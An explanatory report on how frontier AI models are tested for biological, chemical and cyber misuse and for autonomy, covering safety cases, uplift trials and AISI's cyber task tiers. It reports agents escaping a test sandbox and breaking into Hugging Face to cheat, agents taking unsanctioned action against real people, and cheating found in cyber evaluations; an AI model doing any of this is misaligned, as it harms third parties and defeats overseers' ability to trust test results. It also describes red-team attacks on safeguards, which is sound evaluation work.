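# How frontier AI models are tested for misuse and autonomy

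## What the tests measure and how they support a safety claim

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, government institutes, and independent evaluators test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The tests mainly cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and how much a model can do without human direction. Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards to learn how much effort it takes. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which restrictions.

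A score alone is not enough to make any of those decisions, because a model that does well on a virology exam may or may not bring someone closer to a weapon. Drawing a conclusion about safety from the exam requires an argument whose assumptions can be wrong.

### Misuse and autonomy

Misuse occurs when a person sets out to do harm and a model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September 2026, describes a case in which someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

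Autonomy concerns what a model does, or could do, with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Autonomy risks can also arise when a model does exactly what its developer asks. Anthropic includes among them a system that could automate the work of large research teams, because very fast progress in weapons or in AI itself could upset the balance of power between states.

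### Origins

The early tests concentrated on autonomy. In 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could acquire resources and copy themselves to new machines. Kinniment and colleagues, from the same team, then gave twelve realistic tasks to four agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line. The agents finished only the easiest tasks. The team later became METR, an independent nonprofit. In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a wider suite of tests and ran it on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The suite covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and a model's ability to reason about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

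Governments began testing models at about the same time. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023 and studied more than 30 in its first two years. The United States set up a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within its standards agency, NIST. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. In May 2024 AISI published its first results, which covered models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and their safeguards.

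### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers make it try. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it toward a particular behavior. A safeguard evaluation tests how well protections such as trained refusals and input and output filters hold up against people who want harmful help. The three are easy to confuse because a single test session can provide evidence about all of them.

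A model trained to refuse a virology question scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. Anthropic found that several of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1 were prone to this problem, so it took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training. Capability and safeguards are also separate in the released models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the general public, while Mythos is available to vetted users. Findings about what one model can do therefore apply to the other, but findings about what its safeguards block do not.

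Propensity can turn up in a test that was looking for something else. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in August 2026 with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Those conditions were there to show how well the agents could attack. The agents also took sustained action against real people and organizations that nobody had sanctioned, which is a fact about their tendencies. For misuse, capability and safeguards matter most, since the person supplies the intent. For autonomy, propensity matters as much as capability. (Trained refusal belongs on both sides of the line: it is a tendency of the model, and developers rely on it as a safeguard.)

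### From threat model to decision

A useful safety test starts from a threat model, a description of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and at which steps a model would matter. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to get from a threat model to a safety claim, using cyberattacks as their example. In one of their threat models, a person without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers cannot test this directly, so they use a proxy task, capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden string. They then compare the score with a reference point, in this case the performance of a cybersecurity apprentice, one tier above the non-expert. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to that tier, the developer can claim that it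 does not enable this route to harm, and can take that into account when deciding whether to release it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues advise starting with the threat models that require the least skill, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Each step depends on an assumption. The exercises must resemble the real work, the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, and the list of threat models must be complete. Goemans and colleagues concede that the list cannot cover wholly new kinds of attack, and for those they rely instead on monitoring after release.

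In its biological testing, Anthropic used two long virology tasks to assess the threat from someone with basic training and a known weapon, and treated a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Based on these scores and other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger protections, and kept real-time filters and access controls in place. It is usual to base such a decision on more than one score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, advises in its report on cyber risk that threshold decisions rest on several evaluations together.

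Researchers disagree about whether the threshold should be a number. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative one because they thought a figure would suggest more rigor than the methods had. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for expected harm as the common measure, with benchmark scores used to set the parameters of an explicit risk model. A common number would let outsiders compare companies, which phrases like "significant help" do not. But it would also depend on every guess made in turning a benchmark score into an estimate of harm.

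### Marginal risk

A dangerous answer from a model adds little risk if a search engine gives the same one. Evaluators therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this in two passes, for scenarios that range from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable actors. The first pass estimates each factor in an attack assuming AI brings no significant benefit. The second assumes that all the attackers in the scenario make full use of AI. The difference between the two totals is the marginal risk. In a hypothetical case where ten groups attempt an attack each year and a model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, the model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year.

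How much a model helps depends on the attacker. According to CSIS, AI may add somewhat to the expertise, money and materials an attacker already has. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so it helps a lone novice far less than a state that already has them. The measured benefit also depends on which step the test covers. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS compares this finding with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

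Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead compares release with a world in which the developer does not deploy its assistant, which may well contain rival models. With this second baseline, ten successive models could each add a little risk and pass while the total risk kept growing. A fixed-year baseline avoids this problem, but it is less useful for estimating what a developer would prevent by holding back one particular model.

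### The techniques

Six kinds of test supply most of the evidence. The costs below are relative to one another.

| Technique | What testers observe | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | How many expert-level questions the model answers correctly | Low per run, though experts must write the questions and set a human baseline | The model has, or lacks, knowledge that a threat model requires |
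| Trials with people | How much better a group does with the model than without it | High: recruitment, supervision, sometimes a laboratory | The model does, or does not, make people more successful at a given part of the work |
| Agent tasks | Whether the model completes multi-step work with tools, compared with skilled people | Moderate: software environments, computing, human comparison | The model can, or cannot, do work of a given kind and length unaided |
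| Cyber ranges | How far an agent gets in a multi-step attack on a simulated network | Moderate to high: engineers must build a realistic network | The model can, or cannot, join separate skills into an attack on that kind of network |
| Safeguard attacks | How much time and skill it takes to extract harmful help | High: skilled attackers, who must keep trying after release | The safeguards hold against attackers of a stated skill and patience |
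| Assessments inside companies | Whether staff work faster, and which of their tasks the model can take over | Modest in money, but it needs inside access | The model does not yet replace researchers or sharply speed up the developer's research |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* groups tests differently, by the argument they support. A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged acceptable. A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a specific ability that the harm requires, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. A *threat simulation assessment* runs a long stretch of the scenario from end to end. The same technique can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a set of virology questions can serve a relative assessment if the model's score is compared with that of last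 year's model, or a bottleneck assessment if it is compared with the scores of a panel of virologists. A trial with people can test one bottleneck or simulate most of a plot, and the Forum acknowledges that the line between these two kinds of assessment is not always precise.

The Forum's scheme shows clearly what a developer can conclude from a test. For example, if a model scores below one that was safe without safeguards, the developer may need no further tests. The scheme is less helpful to a reader who wants to know how a test was run, and it omits tests of new safeguards. Classifying tests by technique is also imperfect. AISI classes cyber ranges as agent tasks, which is reasonable because a range is an agent task carried out on a network. They have a separate row here because they show whether a model can sustain an attack, while a single exercise shows one skill at a time.

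More realistic tests tend to cost more, but they can still give wrong results. The Forum notes that participants in a trial get a clear goal and sometimes a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Trials can therefore overstate the danger. A small trial can also miss a real effect because of statistical noise.

### Two arguments from the same results

Developers can use test results to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a given use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used safety cases for years. Safety cases for frontier models rely mainly on two forms of argument.

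*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the first argument, which is that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. The developer breaks this claim into specific abilities and shows that the model falls short on each. Goemans and colleagues call this the simplest and best understood argument. Its large practical advantage is that, if true, it stays true when someone finds a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse) or steals the weights.

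The second is that the model is able, but the safeguards hold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a control safety case. Clymer and colleagues show what it takes to make one:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team, people with an incentive to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each member gets through for a given amount of time, and adds time for the account bans a real user would face.
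3. The developer adds that delay to an estimate of how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and combines the result with an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep going.
4. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant leaves the marginal risk, which has to stay below a set limit.

In the invented example above, safeguards that cut the success rate with the model from 3% to 1.5% would cut the added harm from 0.2 attacks a year to 0.05.

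This argument takes more work to maintain than the first. The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers it represents. In this version those are novices with less than $30,000, so the result is not evidence about attacks by a state. New jailbreaks appear after release, so the developer has to keep attacking its own safeguards and act before the estimated risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues also exclude models with downloadable weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

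A developer would therefore prefer to argue that its model is unable to cause the harm. That argument requires a test that the model fails. As models improve, they pass the existing tests, and the developer has to find a harder one that is closer to the real harm. Such tests cost more, and legal and safety constraints limit how close they can come. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. That left the trend in capabilities, which it called highly noisy, and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". Expert opinions can also differ widely. When three chemistry specialists rated the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero out of four.

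The conclusions are often uncertain. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that it could not definitively rule out that most of the frontier models it tested fall in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assumed the model could help with known weapons and relied on safeguards, but argued that it was not capable enough to help with novel ones. Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and errors that take expertise to catch, and held this judgment "with some uncertainty". It also argued that the model could not automate AI research, because the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

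OpenAI changed its safety argument while developing GPT-6 Astra. It had placed earlier models below Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its framework. While Astra was still in testing, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level. By the release on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra had reached Critical, and the case for release rested on strengthened protections.

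## Biological and chemical misuse: question tests and trials with people

Question sets and trials with people have so far produced different results on how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Models have outscored expert virologists on question sets since 2025, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish the work than novices who had only the internet.

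### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), an early question test from 2024, measures background knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Later question sets are closer to the problems people face in the lab.

One question test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed) and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking out every true one and no false ones.

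This scoring makes guessing nearly useless, since a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024. It also makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a question has six statements and the judgments are independent. A virologist who judges each statement correctly a little under 78% of the time gets the whole question right about 22% of the time, while a model that judges each correctly 91% of the time gets it right about 57% of the time. These whole-question figures are close to the actual scores of human experts and recent frontier models.

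The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). On average they got 22% right. The leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialties. The expert baseline therefore measures what a specialist can do alone and fairly quickly. A working laboratory, where people have more time and ask one another for help, would presumably do better.

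Anthropic treats a VCT score at or above the expert average as notable, and its recent models score far above that average. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 in April 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 in June, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September. Small gaps between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test to suit newer models, the score of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and that of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Results on the full test also cannot be compared with those in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which cover only the 107 questions without images.

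AISI tests models with its own open-ended questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts average 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, according to AISI. These experts have PhDs or equivalent professional experience, which can mean four or more years in biosecurity policy. Elsewhere in the same report, AISI puts the average for biology PhD holders at 40 to 50%, so the expert baseline depends partly on who counts as an expert. AISI also has models troubleshoot laboratory problems and write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. By December 2025, the best models outperformed PhD-level experts on the open-ended questions, the protocols and the troubleshooting.

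Longer answers need a marking scheme, and the scheme can distort the result. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, below Mythos Preview's 0.81 and just under the threshold that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points, rather than to a loss of ability. The company also plans to retire an automated test of whether models can design DNA that gets past screening at companies that make DNA to order. The test's grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not, and Anthropic now doubts that the scores are a useful measure of whether the designs are biologically viable.

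### What a score above expert level leaves out

Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A test can become much less useful before then, once every new model passes the reference point that mattered. Scores on the VCT can still rise, but several Claude models in a row have outscored the average virologist, so that comparison no longer helps anyone decide what to do about the next model.

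Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation task by task in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the think tank RAND. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. Many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer gave useful information, but a harder group still separated the models. Most of the recent progress came on difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk.

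How much this progress matters for a weapon depends on what the questions leave out. Each question already describes the problem in the right technical terms, whereas someone doing the work has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. They also need to handle cells and equipment, find materials and a place to work, and keep a long series of steps on track. Some of this gap appears even in work done at a computer. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models did better than before on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

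### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial can capture more of this. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model and randomly assign them to two groups, so that any difference in talent or motivation between the groups is due to chance. One group gets a model, while the control group usually gets only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as the share of people who finish or the number of serious errors in a written plan.

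Graders should be blind to which group the work came from. Participants can see whether they have a chatbot, and those who have one may expect to do better and try harder. No placebo exists that would offset this effect.

A trial also needs enough successes. Statistical power, the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size, depends on how many people succeed as well as on how many take part. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with the internet and 10% can complete it with a model. With 80 people in each group, the expected result is 4 successes without the model and 8 with it. But if the model made no difference, 8 or more of those 12 successes would still fall in the model group about 18% of the time by chance. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so they would report no significant effect even though the effect is real. With 12 successes, the split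 would have to be at least 10 to 2 to get below 5%. With 800 people in each group, the same success rates would give about 40 successes against 80, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

For this reason, the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) is more useful than whether the result was statistically significant. A wide interval around no effect means the trial was largely inconclusive.

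RAND and OpenAI each published trials in 2024. In most public studies from that period, participants planned protocols or looked up information (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The few studies that included laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site, ran the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety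 classifiers switched off. The 76 people in the control group had the internet with all known AI tools blocked, and they could read forums but not post questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

The participants' five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles, and measuring RNA. Together, these stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the middle three. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. But they did not have to set up the laboratory or buy anything, and the researchers had simplified some of the work.

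The blinding was unusually careful. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups before anyone assessed them. This mattered because the team relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial had ended. Such a change can bias a result if researchers know which group it will favor, but they did not yet know. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

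Only nine people completed all three central tasks: four with access to models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to models multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

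Other measures suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the results were in, they also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

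Analyses added afterward deserve less weight than the planned one, because researchers who check enough measures will find some that favor the model by luck. The upper end of the pooled estimate is still useful because it suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to make a novice more than about two and a half times as successful on a typical task of this kind.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found a much larger effect on work that needs no laboratory. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices were right about 5% of the time with the internet alone and more than 17% of the time with models. They describe the novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy rate with models was about three and a half times the rate without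 them. AISI found an effect of similar size, 4.7 times the odds, for virus-recovery protocols, which were also written work.

On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. The novices with models also scored higher than experts on a companion test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). Few of the people with models showed any sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

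This study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial does not. Its comparisons with experts rest on ten people without science backgrounds, who did the written and multiple-choice work. They alternated between working with and without models, which removes differences in ability between the groups but is not random assignment. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds, did coding and design tasks, typically one each. Some participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, which an ordinary novice would lack. The experts had at most half an hour for each question, while Zhang and colleagues set out to give the novices ample time.

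Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets. In a long virology design task, participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task drew on, and they suspect that this meant participants only had to read the paper, not find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky. If their explanation is right, much of the help a model gives a novice on such a task comes from finding the right paper quickly.

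### Planning trials for Claude models

Anthropic tests its models in trials with people before major releases. The participants write plans but don't carry them out. Most have PhDs, because the company mainly wants to know whether a model can replace rare expertise. The table lists the recent tests. The details for Claude Mythos 5.2 come from system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

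| Model | Participants and task | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists write a protocol for recovering a virus | 12 with the model, 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6; significantly better protocols than with the internet only | Anthropic |
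| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 PhD-level biologists plan a catastrophic scenario | Results for earlier models | No plan both owed much to the model and looked likely to succeed | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 10 PhD chemists plan around a novel agent | 7 with the model, 3 with the internet only | Significant uplift, but plans that still faced problems of physics and scale | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 teams of three plan a catastrophic biological scenario | All teams had the model | Every plan had critical gaps | Anthropic |
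| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 5 PhD-level biologists, each with an expert in using models, plan a defense against a crop disease | Specialists and generalists, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two apart | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 16 people on each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model | 15 working days; no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Mowshowitz |

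The April protocol trial is the most informative of these, because it had a control group and a concrete measure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable, and the group with Mythos Preview averaged well above that. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one contained two critical errors. Even with a perfect protocol, someone would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult for experts.

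Results vary a lot between groups of this size. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, so people appeared to do worse with its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain some of the difference, and chance could explain the rest. The chemistry trial is even less reliable because its control group had three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist would greatly change the estimated effect.

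Anthropic's crop disease exercises compared teams of specialists with teams of generalists. In the first, held in June with three teams of each kind, two of the generalist teams beat all the specialists. In September the specialists had a small lead. Together the two rounds suggest that a model can make up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge. They cannot measure uplift, because every team had the model.

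Anthropic asks graders how long the work would have taken without AI. They estimated that the June strategies, which teams finished in 16 hours, would have taken 72.5 working days on average. In the November exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

Such judgments are a poor replacement for a control group. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues repeatedly asked participants how useful models were or would have been. Over six weeks, participants who had models came to see them as less useful, while those who had none grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability.

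### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Low statistical power is part of the answer, because Active Site's trial could easily have missed a real but moderate benefit. Suppose a novice must complete three independent steps and has a 40% chance at each. The chance of finishing is 6.4%, close to what Active Site's control group achieved. If a model raises the chance at each step to 50%, the chance of finishing nearly doubles, to 12.5%, but a trial of that size would miss the improvement about two times in three.

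If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.16, as they did for the work at the computer, about 17 of the 77 people in the model group should have finished. Only four did, and bad luck alone cannot explain the difference.

The Active Site trial gives mixed evidence for tacit knowledge, the explanation many people suggest first. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, presumably because video can show a technique that text can only describe. However, more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it takes tacit knowledge, and this was the task on which models seemed to help most.

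Wrong advice explains a good part of the failure on another task, DNA assembly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for this task. Participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA to join, a step done on a computer, where a model ought to be useful. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials had ordered the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the right product, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

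But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, some right and some wrong. From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Practical difficulty also played a part, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

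Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so counting on an attacker's inexperience is a weak defense. The Active Site results support this argument for growing cells, but less so for the complete sequence, which more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to finish. The evidence on this side is also less independent than it looks, because SecureBio helped build the VCT, took part in the computer trial and the reanalysis, and published the essay by Jia and colleagues.

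Novices may also get much less from a model than it could give them. On the molecular biology questions in the computer trial, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Some of them must have failed to ask for the right answer or to recognize it. When novices with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask about something on the bench. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more were not significantly better at growing cells. If poor use was the problem, novices probably lacked skill at questioning a model and checking its replies.

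When Mythos Preview wrote the virus protocol by itself in five runs, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the PhD-level biologists who worked with it in Anthropic's trial. Despite their expertise, the biologists do not seem, on average, to have caught the errors that mattered.

Both trials used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models' age cannot explain why novices gained so much at a computer and so little in a laboratory. The models' age is still a good reason to doubt that the laboratory result holds today. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written prompts, and they think a new trial could find more uplift.

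Newer models still make mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of tenfold or more and gave figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others tended to carry them into their plans.

A laboratory trial with current models would show how much the improvement helps a novice. Time may be a larger obstacle than money. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. A large trial took four people more than a year, though METR expects later trials can go faster without losing rigor.

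## Cyberattack ability: single challenges and simulated networks

Most of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so testers can have a model attempt the work on practice systems, without a laboratory or volunteers to carry out its instructions. In late 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network every time it tried. That network had no security team, so it is difficult to say how the model would do against a real company.

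### Single challenges

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a security flaw to read a hidden string called the flag. The model gets tools such as a command line and keeps working until it submits the flag or uses up its budget.

A program then compares the submission with the correct string. This avoids the difficulty of grading long virology answers, and a model has almost no chance of guessing a flag. But the score is all or nothing, so a model that finds the flaw but can't quite exploit it gets the same zero as one that never found it. A correct flag also doesn't show how the model got it, which matters because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

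AISI had 95 of these "narrow" tasks in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need. For comparisons over time it uses a subset of 70, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down as follows:

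- **Technical non-expert:** 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst.
- **Apprentice:** 25 tasks that call for roughly one to three years in cybersecurity.
- **Practitioner:** 19 tasks that call for three to ten years.
- **Expert:** 8 tasks that call for ten years or more.

These labels are approximate. In its 2025 trends report, AISI described apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience. The labels also describe the tasks rather than the model. A model that solves expert tasks has shown it can do certain difficult things, but a person with ten years in the field has also learned much that the suite doesn't cover. With only eight expert tasks in the subset, solving one more or one fewer changes a model's score on that tier by 12.5 percentage points.

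Even so, the improvement is too large for the labels to explain. According to AISI, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

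The order of the leading models is less certain. AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterward and reported that it scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's own score between the two reports, so it is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 was better. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, clearly behind both.

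### AISI's trend

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It measures a task's length by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

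Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger weakness. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process, so the suite can't show how much longer a task would have to be before the model fails.

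### The Last Ones

To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The best known is The Last Ones, an imitation company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to one part of the network. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

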